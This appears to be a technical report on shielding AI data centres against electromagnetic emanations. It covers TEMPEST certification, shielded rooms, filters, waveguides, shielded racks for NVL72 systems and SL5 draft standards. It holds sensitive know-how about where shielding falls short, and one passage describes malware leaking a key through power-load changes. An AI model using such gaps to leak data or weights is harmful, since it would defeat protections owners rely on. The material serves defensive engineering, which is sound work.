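BSI warns that manufacturing faults, ageing, defects or tampering can make certified equipment leak more while it continues to work normally. German rules therefore require tests before first use and at intervals afterwards. For a Level A machine, these tests need special instruments and a procedure written for that model. BSI lists three laboratories that can carry out full approval tests for Level A and eight that can do so for the zone classes.

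### Turning a commercial computer into a certified one

Specialist companies often rebuild commercial computers into TEMPEST versions. NSA's list names the company that made the TEMPEST version rather than the original manufacturer.

The rebuilders try to close each path a signal can leave by. They use a metal case and press conductive gaskets into its seams, because radio waves can escape through a long, narrow gap. They fit a filter where the power cable enters, which passes mains current and blocks higher frequencies. They may clamp ferrites, which are rings of magnetic material, around cables to suppress stray currents. Fibre-optic ports help because glass does not conduct electricity. A display is harder to treat because its screen is a large opening in the metal. They cover it with a transparent conductive layer or a fine mesh.

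Equipto Electronics, an Illinois maker of shielded enclosures, offers a computer of this kind. According to Microwaves & RF's *TEMPEST Shielding Keeps Signal Information Safe* (2020), it has an Intel i7 processor, a power-line filter and optional fibre ports, in a case about 47 cm high, 17 cm wide and 44 cm deep. Customers can specify the motherboard. According to Equipto's *New TEMPEST PC Features Intel i7 Processor and ATX Motherboard*, they can also have the company repackage an HP or Dell computer.

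The choice of motherboard is hard to reconcile with the rules on configuration, because under a system like Germany's each new motherboard would create a new product that needs its own approval. Microwaves & RF describes the computer as certified to SDIP-27 Level A, while Equipto's press release says the delivered system "will be certified", which fits those rules better. The magazine names neither the authority nor the laboratory behind the certificate. A buyer would need to ask for both names, and for proof that the certificate covers the chosen motherboard.

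An AI server would need the same kinds of gaskets and filters as this desktop computer, but it draws far more power, has more network connections and has to remove much more heat.

### Checking a seller's claim

In its 2012 guidelines, the Council of the European Union acknowledged that buyers often lack the knowledge or test facilities to check whether equipment meets the standard and have to rely on what the company tells them. A buyer could ask the national TEMPEST authority for a certificate or other confirmation. NATO and some national authorities also published lists of approved products, but technology changed so fast that keeping the lists up to date became a burden.

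The Council's solution was to approve companies as well as products. A national authority examines a company's test facilities, production controls, staff clearances and test records, and inspects the company at least every two years. For a company with fewer than ten prototypes, the Council recommends that the authority endorse the test records for at least 70% of them before accrediting the company. The authority must eventually endorse the records for all of them.

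An approved company may gradually gain the right to certify its own equipment. The Council recommends that a newcomer start with production units, using the short test, and move on to prototypes for Levels B and C once it has proved itself. It advises authorities to be reluctant to extend this right to Level A, because that equipment is used where the threat is greatest. Even when a company certifies its own equipment, the authority must endorse the decision before the company offers the equipment to a customer. Self-certification brings new products to market faster but gives the seller a larger part in judging its own work.

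NATO has moved the same way. It adopted SDIP-55, its rules for qualifying and controlling vendors, in 2010. Its 2021 directive provides for a catalogue that lists TEMPEST vendors rather than their products. National authorities endorse the vendors, and each entry must be updated at least once a year. However, NATO warns on its website of a backlog of approved products still to be added to the catalogue and of delays in answering queries.

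These vendor lists help a buyer reject an unknown seller, but they don't prove that a particular server has passed. Germany still publishes lists of approved devices, and a government agency that wants an unlisted device must check with BSI. BSI also requires suppliers to enclose the component list from the approval test, so the buyer can compare the delivered machine with the one that passed.

Buyers who suspect that a new machine does not comply remain in a weak position. The Council's procedure requires them to provide evidence of the fault, if necessary by hiring a test laboratory. The national authority can then order a retest or make its own measurements. The authority is an obvious ally for a government department, but a private AI company may have less access to it.

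Private companies also have little control over which products get approved. BSI allows tested equipment to be used outside government, but it accepts an application for a new approval only with proof that a federal authority needs the product. A German AI developer could therefore buy a machine that BSI had already approved but could not get a new AI server approved only for its own use.

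## How a shielded room protects ordinary servers

A company that cannot get its servers certified can put ordinary ones in a metal-shielded room. The room needs enough metal to weaken every field the servers might give off, and a way to bring in power, data, air and people without letting those fields out. Its builder does not need to know how the servers' circuits leak.

### What metal does to a wave

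Metal reflects most of a radio wave and absorbs much of the rest. A wave's impedance is the ratio of its electric field to its magnetic field, and in open space it is 377 ohms. The impedance of a good conductor is a small fraction of an ohm. The larger the mismatch between the two, the more of the wave the metal reflects.

The part of the wave that the metal doesn't reflect enters it and drives currents that turn the wave's energy into heat, so the field weakens as it goes deeper. The skin depth is the distance over which the field falls to about 37% of its strength, a loss of 8.7 dB. In copper it is about 0.17 mm at 150 kHz. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the frequency, so at 15 MHz it is a tenth of that. A metal sheet therefore absorbs high frequencies much better than low ones.

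*Facility Design*, a chapter of the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and Tempest Protection for Facilities* (1990), adds up the losses for a copper sheet a quarter of a millimetre thick. A 150 kHz wave from a distant source loses 130 dB, nearly all of it by reflection. The result is much worse if the source is a loop of current 30 cm away, such as the wiring around a power converter. Close to a loop the field is mostly magnetic, so its impedance is low and less of it reflects. The chapter's formulas then give these results for the same sheet:

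| Field reaching the copper sheet | Reflection | Absorption | Correction for a thin sheet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kHz, distant source | 117 dB | 13 dB | Under 1 dB | 130 dB |
| 150 kHz, magnetic, source 30 cm away | 56 dB | 13 dB | Under 1 dB | 69 dB |
| 1 kHz, magnetic, source 30 cm away | 34 dB | 1 dB | −10 dB | 25 dB |

The correction matters when the sheet absorbs little, because energy then bounces back and forth inside the metal and some of it escapes on the far side.

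Low-frequency magnetic fields are the hardest to stop because reflection and absorption both weaken as the frequency falls. The formulas also assume a flat sheet several wavelengths across, but at 150 kHz a wavelength is two kilometres, so a cautious designer ignores reflection and counts only absorption. On that basis, *Facility Design* calculates that 90 dB of shielding at 10 kHz takes 6.8 mm of copper but only about 0.5 mm of steel. Most shielded rooms are made of steel because it responds much more strongly than copper to magnetic fields, which makes its skin depth far smaller even though it conducts less well.

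The weakness at low frequencies is less serious than it looks, because a slowly changing magnetic field induces only a small voltage in an attacker's antenna and fades quickly with distance.

### What NSA 94-106 requires

The requirements in NSA 94-106 follow the same pattern. Krieger Specialty Products' *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide from a maker of shielded doors, lists them by type of field:

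| Frequency | Magnetic field | Electric field | Plane wave (far field) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 20 dB | 70 dB | – |
| 10 kHz | 56 dB | 100 dB | – |
| 100 kHz | 90 dB | 100 dB | – |
| 1 MHz | 100 dB | 100 dB | – |
| 10 MHz | – | 100 dB | – |
| 100 MHz, 400 MHz, 1 GHz and 10 GHz | – | – | 100 dB |

The specification requires 20 dB of attenuation for magnetic fields at 1 kHz, which leaves a tenth of the field, and it sets no requirement below 1 kHz. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the useful signal from an H200's supply cable below 20 kHz, so a room can meet the specification and still let through a fair amount of the signal's lowest frequencies.

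The specification also stops at 10 GHz, and some links inside AI servers may produce energy above that. An owner can ask for a room rated for higher frequencies. ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure*, a 2026 data sheet for a modular room, gives a rating of 100 dB up to 40 GHz.

The NSA also has a less strict specification, 73-2A, which builders usually meet with metal foil or conductive fabric. According to Krieger Specialty Products, it requires 50 dB of attenuation for electric fields and plane waves, and 10 dB for magnetic fields at 1 kHz.

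### Why joints and doors decide the result

If a room had no joints or holes, half a millimetre of steel would be ample at most of these frequencies. Suppose the walls weaken a signal by 120 dB and a poor door seal weakens it by 60 dB. The field escaping at the door is then a thousand times as strong as the field coming through the walls, so thicker steel would make no difference.

A hole lets substantial fields through once it is wider than about a sixth of a wavelength, which is 5 mm at 10 GHz. Smaller gaps leak too, though the field fades quickly beyond them. A seam can leak without a visible gap. Currents flow across the inner surface of the shield, and if paint, rust or a loose screw impedes them at a joint, the resulting voltage across the joint radiates a field on the other side.

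The Army's engineers cite tests of new bolted rooms, each measured at 56 points. In one room, the average attenuation of magnetic fields at 200 kHz was 92 dB, with a standard deviation of 17 dB. If the readings followed a normal distribution, about one in six was below 75 dB. Nobody had yet looked for the leaks and repaired them, so a finished room should do better. Even so, an average is a poor guide to security, because an attacker can look for the weakest point. The National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), the text of NSA 94-106, rates the whole room by its lowest attenuation reading.

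A door is a seam that people open and close all day. Its edge has rows of springy copper-alloy fingers that press against the frame, and dirt or a few bent fingers can spoil the contact. An open door leaves a hole in the shield. In *Criteria for the Design ... of Walk-in Radio-Frequency-Shielded Enclosures* (1999), Canada's signals-intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), recommends a lockway if people open the door more than ten times an hour or keep it open more than 4% of the time. A lockway is a small lobby with a shielded door at each end, wired so that only one can open at a time.

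A cable or metal pipe that passes through the shield picks up signals inside and radiates them outside, almost regardless of the hole's size. CSE recommends bringing all services through one metal plate, where inspectors can check them together. Builders must filter every wire that crosses the shield, but can run anything nonconductive through a tube.

### Tubes too narrow for radio waves

A metal tube can guide a radio wave only if the wave's frequency is above a certain value, the cut-off. Below it, the wave cannot travel along the tube and its field dies away exponentially from the entrance. Engineers call such a tube a waveguide below cut-off. For a round tube of diameter $d$, with $c$ the speed of light, the cut-off frequency is:

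$$f_c = \frac{1.841\,c}{\pi d}$$

Well below the cut-off, the field loses about 32 dB for each diameter of length. Closer to it, the loss is smaller. For a tube of length $L$:

$$\text{loss in dB} \approx 32 \cdot \frac{L}{d} \cdot \sqrt{1 - (f/f_c)^2}$$

Suppose an optical fibre enters a room through a tube 6 mm wide and 30 mm long. The tube's cut-off frequency is about 29 GHz. At 10 GHz the square root is 0.94, so the tube attenuates signals by 30 dB per diameter of length. It is five diameters long, so the total attenuation is 150 dB, well above the 100 dB required.

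That calculation assumes a tube full of air. CSE warns that glass or plastic filling much of the tube can lower the cut-off enough for the room to fail its 10 GHz test. In the worst case, a material that halves the speed of the wave fills the whole tube, which also halves the cut-off. The 6 mm tube's cut-off would fall to about 15 GHz, and the tube would still weaken a 10 GHz wave by about 117 dB. But a 10 mm tube's cut-off would fall from 18 GHz to 9 GHz, letting the 10 GHz wave through. Several narrow tubes are therefore safer than one wide tube packed with cables.

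The cable must also contain no metal. Many optical cables have a steel wire for strength or a metal sheath, and either would carry signals through the tube at any frequency. Some buyers accept a weaker fibre entry. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships, requires 100 dB of shielding up to 1 GHz for an enclosure with a fibre cable fitted, but only 60 dB at 10 GHz.

An AI server's network traffic can leave the room by fibre in this way, without a filter. Air can pass through a honeycomb of narrow tubes, and coolant through a pipe designed on the same principle.

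### What a power-line filter lets through

Power must enter on metal conductors, so each one, including the neutral, passes through a filter at the shield. The filter's coils resist rapid changes in current, and its capacitors give fast signals an easy path back to the shield. Mains current at 50 or 60 Hz changes slowly enough to pass with little loss. NSA allows a voltage drop of up to 2%.

NSA requires filters to weaken signals by 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, while CSE requires the same 100 dB only from 14 kHz. An AI server's supply current can carry revealing signals below 14 kHz, and a filter that only meets CSE's requirement is not guaranteed to weaken them. Owners should therefore order filters that meet NSA's requirement.

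Even those filters cannot hide slow changes in power draw. If the servers draw more power for half a second, the extra energy has to come from outside unless something inside the room has stored it. The rhythm of a synchronised training run, with steps of about a second, would pass through the filters almost unchanged.

Malicious software could also send data out deliberately through changes in the current the room draws. If it raised or lowered the servers' load once a second to send one bit each time, it could send a 256-bit key in less than five minutes. The attacker would have to pick this signal out of the room's total current, which could be hard with many busy servers. Batteries inside the room, or software that keeps the load steady, would make it even harder.

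Heavy currents can also weaken a filter by saturating the magnetic cores of its coils, so the coils resist fast signals less. CSE therefore wants filters tested at loads from 10% to 100% of their rating. NSA has testers first run each power filter at full load for ten hours, during which its case may warm by no more than 25°C. These tests under load matter more for AI servers than for a room of desktop computers. A set of 100-amp filters on a 480-volt three-phase supply can carry at most about 83 kW, enough for several servers with eight accelerators each.

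### Foil in the wall is not a shielded room

RAND's Security Level 5 cites ICD 705, the US construction specifications for SCIFs. A company could follow these specifications fully and still not have a room that meets NSA 94-106. Under ICD 705, the government's TEMPEST adviser for the project decides whether the room needs a radio barrier at all. If it does, the standard design is a layer of foil between two sheets of drywall.

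In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* sets out the differences:

| Feature | ICD 705 foil barrier | NSA 94-106 enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded surfaces | Walls, with the foil turned 15 to 20 cm onto the floor and ceiling | All six sides |
| Shielded doors | Not required | Required |
| Filters on wires | Not required | Required |
| Treated openings for pipes and air | Not required | Required |
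| Performance figure | None | Up to 100 dB |

The foil itself can shield well. The maker of the product named in ICD 705 reports shielding above 100 dB between 100 MHz and about 1.5 GHz, measured on a small sample fixed to a steel test room. In a real wall, builders screw the second sheet of drywall through the foil, and every screw makes a hole, even if the foil is a more expensive one.

In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* compares measurements from two finished or nearly finished facilities. One strictly followed NSA 94-106. The other had an ICD 705 foil wall plus several protections that ICD 705 leaves out: shielding on the floor and ceiling, shielded doors, power filters, and waveguides for air and plumbing. Even so, the foil facility performed worse by an average of at least 55 dB, and by up to 80 dB at the worst point. If the first facility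 only just reached 100 dB, the second averaged no more than about 45 dB, which would fall short of Kuhn's 60 dB.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the foil, because the two buildings differed in other ways. The second facility had windows, and shielded windows typically provide only 40 to 80 dB of shielding at 10 GHz. Its owner had asked for just 10 to 30 dB at 90 MHz, 900 MHz and 6 GHz, so the magazine had to compare readings at those frequencies with readings at 100 MHz, 1 GHz and 10 GHz from the other building. On the other hand, testers measured the foil before the builders screwed on the last layer of drywall, so the finished walls probably shielded less well. A basic ICD 705 room, without the added doors and filters, would probably provide even less shielding.

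ICD 705 often relies partly on the distance between the SCIF and the edge of the site, rather than on shielding alone. An AI company in a shared building may not have that distance, so it should specify the required shielding in decibels in its contract and pay for the parts needed to achieve it. An unfiltered copper cable carries signals out wherever it crosses the shield. In Compliance Magazine describes projects that filtered the power lines but left copper data cables unfiltered because they came up through the floor.

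Doors can also add unexpected cost. According to the magazine, no door on the market meets both the usual soundproofing requirements for a SCIF and the radio requirements of NSA 94-106. Fitting a high-security lock into a 100 dB door usually means modifying the lock, which voids its security rating. Builders therefore hang two doors, one to block sound and hold the lock, and the other to block radio signals.

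### The May 2026 guide specification

US military designers start from a template when they write a contract for a shielded room. The newest template, *TEMPEST Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), from the US Navy's facilities engineering command (NAVFAC), covers rooms under 50 square metres that an owner can take apart and move. NAVFAC asks designers of larger rooms to contact it before they begin.

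The walls are panels of 19 mm plywood or hardboard with thin galvanised steel glued to both faces. Steel channels 3 mm thick clamp the panels together, with a screw every 75 to 100 mm. Installers tighten all the screws equally to keep the pressure even along the seam. NAVFAC forbids foil in these rooms because it is too fragile. Outside the shield, each pipe or duct needs a non-conducting section at least 15 cm long, so that it cannot carry signals away from the room.

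NAVFAC's default performance figures are much lower than those of NSA 94-106, although it uses that specification's test frequencies. Designers can replace the defaults, and NAVFAC's older template, *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), starts from higher ones:

| Room | Magnetic field | Electric field and plane wave |
|---|---|---|
| NSA 94-106 | 56 dB at 10 kHz, 100 dB at 1 MHz | 100 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz |
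| NAVFAC, demountable, default | 20 dB at 10 kHz, 50 dB at 10 MHz | 60 dB from 1 kHz to 18 GHz |
| NAVFAC, welded, default | 60 dB at 14 kHz, 100 dB at 200 kHz | 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz |
| ETS-Lindgren, modular, maker's rating | 56 dB at 14 kHz, 100 dB at 100 kHz | At least 100 dB from 14 kHz to 40 GHz |

A buyer who asks only for a room "to the 2026 specification" could therefore get one that protects against Kuhn's attacker at 30 metres but not against an attacker standing right next to the wall.

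Whether a bolted room can reliably provide 100 dB is less certain. The Army's engineers wrote in 1990 that 100 dB generally requires welded steel. Krieger Specialty Products now says its new modular rooms exceed 100 dB and its welded ones 120 dB, and ETS-Lindgren sells its modular room as meeting NSA 94-106. But ETS-Lindgren rates that room at 56 dB at 14 kHz, while Krieger's list has 56 dB at 10 kHz, where shielding is slightly harder. A buyer should ask for a measurement at 10 kHz in the finished room.

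NAVFAC requires tests during construction as well as at the end. Workers feed a signal into the shield from its corners and run a hand-held receiver, known as a sniffer, along every seam. They mark any place where the reading jumps by more than 10 dB, then repair and retest until no such places remain.

The acceptance test comes after all the pipes, vents and wires are in. A tester first measures the signal between two antennas with nothing in the way, then repeats the measurement with the shield between them. The difference in signal is the attenuation. NSA prefers to have the transmitter inside and the receiver outside, as they would be in a real attack. NAVFAC requires readings at two or more places on each accessible wall, and around doors, handles, filters, vents, pipes and bolts. The contractor must hand over the test data, not just a certificate. The test plan must also set dates for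 repeating the lowest- and highest-frequency tests after the interior finishes go in, which should catch damage such as that caused by drywall screws.

NAVFAC sets no fixed date for later tests. The contractor must supply a maintenance schedule that includes inspections and tests, and must guarantee the room's performance for one year. NSA asks for five years without major maintenance. CSE is the most specific:

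| When | What the owner checks under the Canadian criteria |
|---|---|
| Every month | Doors, latches and contact fingers |
| Every three months | Accessible shield surfaces, fittings and filters, including any unrecorded holes |
| Every five years | Attenuation, at 400 MHz as a minimum |
| After major work on the shield | Attenuation |

CSE requires the five-year test for industrial owners and recommends it for government owners. A test at 400 MHz can find a worn door seal, but it gives little information about the room's shielding against low-frequency magnetic fields or the filters' performance near 1 kHz. An AI company should therefore repeat the magnetic-field and filter tests too.

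### What the room's test certifies

The acceptance test measures the barrier with the testers' own transmitter, so the result does not depend on which machines are inside. An owner can replace a failed power supply, add a network card or install a new generation of accelerators without affecting the result. Under BSI's rules for certified computers, the same changes could require a short test or a full new approval. The owner of a room needs a new test only after changing the barrier itself, for example to fit larger filters or add cooling openings for new servers.

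The test sets how much the room must weaken a signal, but it doesn't limit how strong a signal may leave the room. If a new server emits a field ten times as strong as the old server's, the field outside is also ten times as strong. A careful owner would measure the emissions of each new model once, or order 20 dB more shielding than the first servers need.

The shield also does nothing against a receiver inside the room. Someone can clip a sensor to a supply cable, record the signals at full strength, and carry the sensor out in a pocket, so the owner still has to control who and what goes in.

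## Shielded racks and cabinets around commercial servers

An owner can also shield a single rack or a small group of racks instead of the whole room. A shielded cabinet has the same parts as a shielded room, but because its metal is close to the servers, it also weakens their signals before they reach a receiver hidden elsewhere in the room.

Supplying enough power and cooling to a shielded cabinet is difficult because it is so small. Most cabinets on sale suit equipment that draws a few kilowatts, whereas a current AI rack draws more than a hundred.

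### Cabinets on the market

ETS-Lindgren's data sheets *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026) and *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026) describe two wheeled cabinets, each about two metres tall with shielded doors at the front and back. The company's *Red Edge EMP Enclosure* (2026) data sheet covers a range sold mainly as protection against electromagnetic pulses, with optional TEMPEST filters. Spectrum Control's *EMSEC Cabinets* and Holland Shielding's *Shielded Racks* (2025) describe competing products. Makers give the usable height in rack units (U), each about 4.4 cm.

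| Cabinet | Usable height | Shielding, according to the maker | Power and cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS-Lindgren 5261-1 | 40U | 80 dB at 5 GHz, 60 dB at 10 GHz | Two 16-amp filters, vents with fans |
| ETS-Lindgren 5260 | 42U | 90 dB at 1 GHz, 100 dB at 10 GHz | 120 volts at 30 amps, vents, optional fans |
| ETS-Lindgren Red Edge | 13U to 48U | At least 80 dB up to 10 GHz | Air or liquid cooling |
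| Spectrum Control | 6U to 42U | At least 60 dB up to 1 GHz; 100 dB up to 18 GHz on request | No figures |
| Holland Shielding Level 2 | Over 42U | Over 120 dB, at unstated frequencies | Filters and vents to order |

The 5260 cabinet reaches 100 dB at 10 GHz but does not meet NSA 94-106, because at 100 kHz it weakens magnetic fields by only 42 dB and the specification requires 90 dB. At that frequency, the field outside could be about 250 times as strong as with a cabinet that just met the specification. This gap matters because server power converters leak at similar frequencies. The 5260's walls are aluminium, which is light but blocks low-frequency magnetic fields less well than steel of the same thickness.

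Some shielding figures are ambiguous or inconsistent. Holland Shielding says its cheaper Level 1 cabinet reduces an incoming attack up to 10,000 times, which is 80 dB if the company means field strength but only 40 dB if it means power. One public buyer's specification on the tender website BidNet Direct requires a cabinet that meets NSA 94-106 but also mentions "up to 60 dB" at 10 GHz, which is 40 dB short of that standard.

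An owner who needs the full specification can order a custom enclosure. ETS-Lindgren says its 5230 series provides NSA 94-106 protection in sizes that hold a 42U rack or larger.

None of these makers publishes how many kilowatts of heat a cabinet can remove. The power supply limits how much heat the servers inside can produce, since almost all the electricity a server draws turns into heat. The 5260's supply provides at most 3.6 kW. The 5261-1's two filters could together carry about 7.4 kW on a 230-volt supply. By comparison, Supermicro, a US server maker, gives the operating power of a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs as 125 to 135 kW. For the newer Vera Rubin racks, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes liquid cooling with a capacity of 227 kW per rack.

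Neither of these ETS-Lindgren cabinets could power even one server with eight one-kilowatt accelerators, once its processors, memory and fans are included. They could still protect the machines that store and hand out encryption keys, which draw much less power. Milexia's *Spectrum Control 7RU 19” EMI Shielded Cabinet* describes a cabinet of suitable size, with a 15-amp power filter and two fibre entries. The cabinet would not protect a key while an AI server outside it was using that key.

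A cabinet can also be part of a certified product. Spectrum Control says its cabinets can make commercial equipment acceptable for TEMPEST use, "subject to testing and certification as a complete configuration". Milexia offers to test custom configurations against NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92. The certificate would then cover the cabinet and its contents together, so the owner could not change servers without a new approval.

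### Why the shield goes around a whole rack

Many AI servers hold eight accelerators in one chassis and exchange data with other servers over fibre, so an owner could shield each server separately. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, however, 72 GPUs spread over 18 trays work as one machine. They communicate through copper links called NVLink, and NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* says that all of these links run through cable cartridges at the back of the rack.

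Each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, each with four pairs of copper wires, so the rack's 72 GPUs use 72 × 18 × 4 = 5,184 pairs. Supermicro lists the link speed as 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU, which works out to about 200 billion bits a second on each pair.

The smallest practical shield goes around the whole rack. If the owner shielded each tray separately, every pair would have to cross a shield, and a filter that stopped the leak would also stop the data. Converting the links to fibre would mean redesigning the machine.

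Moving the trays into a standard shielded cabinet would not work either. The 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and eight power shelves take up about 35U, which is short enough for a 40U cabinet, but they plug into cable cartridges, power bars and coolant pipes that are part of Nvidia's rack. The shield therefore has to hold the complete rack, with space for its connections.

Links between racks usually run over fibre, which can cross a shield without a filter, so an owner can choose how many racks to enclose together. Nvidia's standard building block is a group of eight racks, which the company says requires 1.2 megawatts. Eight racks in a row, each about 60 cm wide, take up roughly 20 square metres with working space in front and behind. This is well within the 50 square metres that NAVFAC's 2026 template allows, so an enclosure for eight racks is in practice a small demountable room.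 Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* describes another option, a factory-made module with a continuous shield on all six sides.

### What has to cross the shield

**Power.** An NVL72 rack has eight power shelves, which convert the incoming supply to direct current for the trays. If each shelf has its own three-phase cable, eight cables enter the rack, with at least 24 conductors that need filters. Eight racks wired this way would have 64 cables and at least 192 conductors that need filters.

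An owner can reduce these numbers by bringing in a few larger supplies and dividing them inside the shield. A set of 100-amp filters carries about 83 kW, so one rack needs two sets and a 1.2-megawatt group needs 15. A second, independent supply to keep the servers running if the first fails would double both figures.

**Fibre.** NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists 576 cables between 576 GPUs and the first layer of network switches, or one per GPU. The list is for servers with eight GPUs each, but at the same ratio an NVL72 rack needs 72 cables, plus more for storage and management. The 5261-1 cabinet comes with one 12-way fibre entry. If each opening takes one cable, a single NVL72 rack would need at least six such entries.

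Putting the first layer of switches inside the shield doesn't help much in a large training cluster. NVIDIA lists another 576 cables from those switches to the next layer, so just as many cables would leave the enclosure. A group that answers users' requests without using other racks needs far fewer outside cables, because prompts and answers use little network capacity.

Each of the nine NVLink switch trays has three copper management ports, for a total of 27 per rack, and the power shelves have more. An owner can connect these ports to a small network switch inside the shielded enclosure and send the traffic out over fibre. Otherwise, each copper cable that leaves the enclosure needs its own filter.

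**Coolant and air.** A liquid-cooled rack needs at least two coolant pipes, one in and one out, so eight separate cabinets need at least 16. A shared enclosure could need only two if the owner puts the pumps and heat exchangers inside it. The GB200 also uses some air cooling, so its shield needs vents. NVIDIA has removed the fans from the compute and switch trays in its newest rack design, which should reduce the airflow a cabinet has to handle.

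| What crosses the shield | One rack | Eight racks in separate cabinets | Eight racks in one enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cables, one per shelf | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Or sets of 100-amp filters, without a spare supply | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Fibre cables for the compute network | 72 | 576 | 576 in a large cluster, fewer if the group works alone |
| Coolant pipes | 2 | 16 | 2 or more |
| Shielded doors | 2 | 16 | 1 or 2 |

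A shared enclosure mainly saves on pipes and doors, and needs about as much power and fibre as separate cabinets. The saving on doors may matter most, because a technician who opens a cabinet to replace a tray also opens the shield. The owner then has to switch off all 72 GPUs beforehand or accept a leak during the repair. In a walk-in enclosure with a lockway, the shield stays closed while people work inside.

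With separate cabinets, a receiver hidden in one rack would pick up much weaker signals from the other seven. A shared enclosure doesn't provide this protection unless the owner adds metal partitions.

Parts for an enclosure may cost little compared with the servers. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from a US non-profit research institute, estimates $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price at $4 million per rack. This includes filters and monitoring equipment as well as sheet metal, and MIRI expects power filters to be among the largest costs.

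The estimate assumes mass production for data centres around the world, so a company that orders one enclosure would probably pay more. It also assumes a simpler design than NSA 94-106 requires. MIRI warns that large airflows, heavy power cables and many optical links would need complicated treatment to reach that level of shielding. Even so, ten times its upper estimate would be less than 5% of the price of the racks.

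### What the SL5 draft standard asks for

RAND's description of Security Level 5 (SL5) gives no figure in decibels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is more specific. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The group wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare.

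The draft puts all systems with network access to protected information in "Red Zones", which are rooms that follow the ICD 705 construction rules. Within the Red Zones, "Weight Enclaves" hold the systems with direct access to protected model weights. Thiergart and colleagues ask for protection at both levels:

| Where | Protection against emanations |
|---|---|
| Red Zone | Radio shielding, dedicated power conditioning, no wireless devices |
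| Weight Enclave systems that process protected models | Shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106 |

They want the Red Zone measures to be "per NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92", which is a test standard for equipment, so a builder cannot use it to choose a wall, door or filter. The US government's separate *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (NSTISSAM TEMPEST/2-95) covers how to install equipment and what to consider in the building around it.

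Taken literally, the reference to TEMPEST/1-92 could mean that every server in a Red Zone must pass the equipment test. That would be much harder to meet, because few AI servers with such certificates are on sale. Thiergart and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they go on to describe shielding and power conditioning for the room, but an operator could spend years planning for the wrong requirement. The draft would be clearer if it set a minimum attenuation for the room and applied TEMPEST/1-92 only to equipment.

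The requirement for racks is also provisional. In an appendix, Thiergart and colleagues list several questions that they have not settled:

- whether shielded racks need to meet NSA 94-106 in full or only a reduced specification
- which TEMPEST zone classification should apply to Red Zones
- whether Weight Enclaves need separation by rack, room or building
- how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share

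Whether a shielded rack is enough depends on the room and the site. An 80 dB cabinet in a room that provides 20 dB of shielding could weaken a radio signal by about 100 dB, as long as no cable or pipe carries the signal past both shields. If the owner also keeps attackers at least 30 metres away, only 60 dB is needed in total, by Kuhn's calculation. Several cabinets on sale provide that much at most radio frequencies.

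A reduced specification could thus be enough against an antenna outside the site, but it should still require strong power filters to limit signals that leak out along the power lines.

Another part of the draft supports putting one shield around the whole Weight Enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, so that nobody can copy the weights out quickly. If the shield follows the same boundary, only the speed-limited links have to cross it. The fast fibre between racks stays inside, whereas shielding each rack separately would leave hundreds of fast cables crossing the shields. But an enclave for training a large model could fill a hall, and its owner would then need a shielded building rather than cabinets.

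The task force does not appear to have published a version 0.2. Thiergart was scheduled to present the draft at a July workshop held by NIST (2026).

### Designing the data centre to need fewer openings

An operator can make shielding easier by limiting what the servers do. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models but do not train new ones. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Users must accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

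RAND says operators can build these facilities now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it reported that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's summary of the design focuses on controlling data flow and gives no shielding figures, so an operator would need another source for those.

Comer (of RAND) and Young make similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). Their example is a data centre with no networking, fixed software, very few people on site and restrictions on which physical materials can come in. The design tolerates delays and interruptions in service.

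These restrictions would also help with shielding, although neither design relies on them for that. The shield would need fewer fibre entries because there are fewer network links, and its doors would wear less because people visit less often. If the service can stop temporarily, technicians can switch a rack off before opening its cabinet. Fixed software also gives an attacker fewer chances to install a program that turns the hardware into a transmitter. But the processors would still draw as much power when they run, so a 135 kW rack would still need to get 135 kW of heat out through the shield.

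## Cooling by air through shielded vents

A shield around an air-cooled server needs vents that let air through but keep radio waves in. In a room wall, these vents can be as large as the owner likes, but a certified low-emission server has to fit them into its own front and back, which are already crowded. A low-emission box the size of a 10U server can shed about 10 kW of heat before air cooling becomes impractical, but NVIDIA's air-cooled servers of that size draw more than 14 kW.

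### How much air a server needs

In an air-cooled server, the air has to carry away nearly all the power the server draws. If a volume $V$ of air passes through each second, its mass is $\rho V$, where $\rho$ is the density of air. Warming that mass by $\Delta T$ degrees takes $\rho V c\,\Delta T$ joules, where $c$ is the heat capacity of air. Setting this equal to the server's power $P$ gives the airflow:

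$$V = \frac{P}{\rho\, c\, \Delta T}$$

Air has a density of about 1.2 kg/m³ and a heat capacity of about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through the server, removing each kilowatt of heat takes about 0.055 m³ of air per second. A 10 kW server with eight accelerators therefore needs about 0.55 m³ per second.

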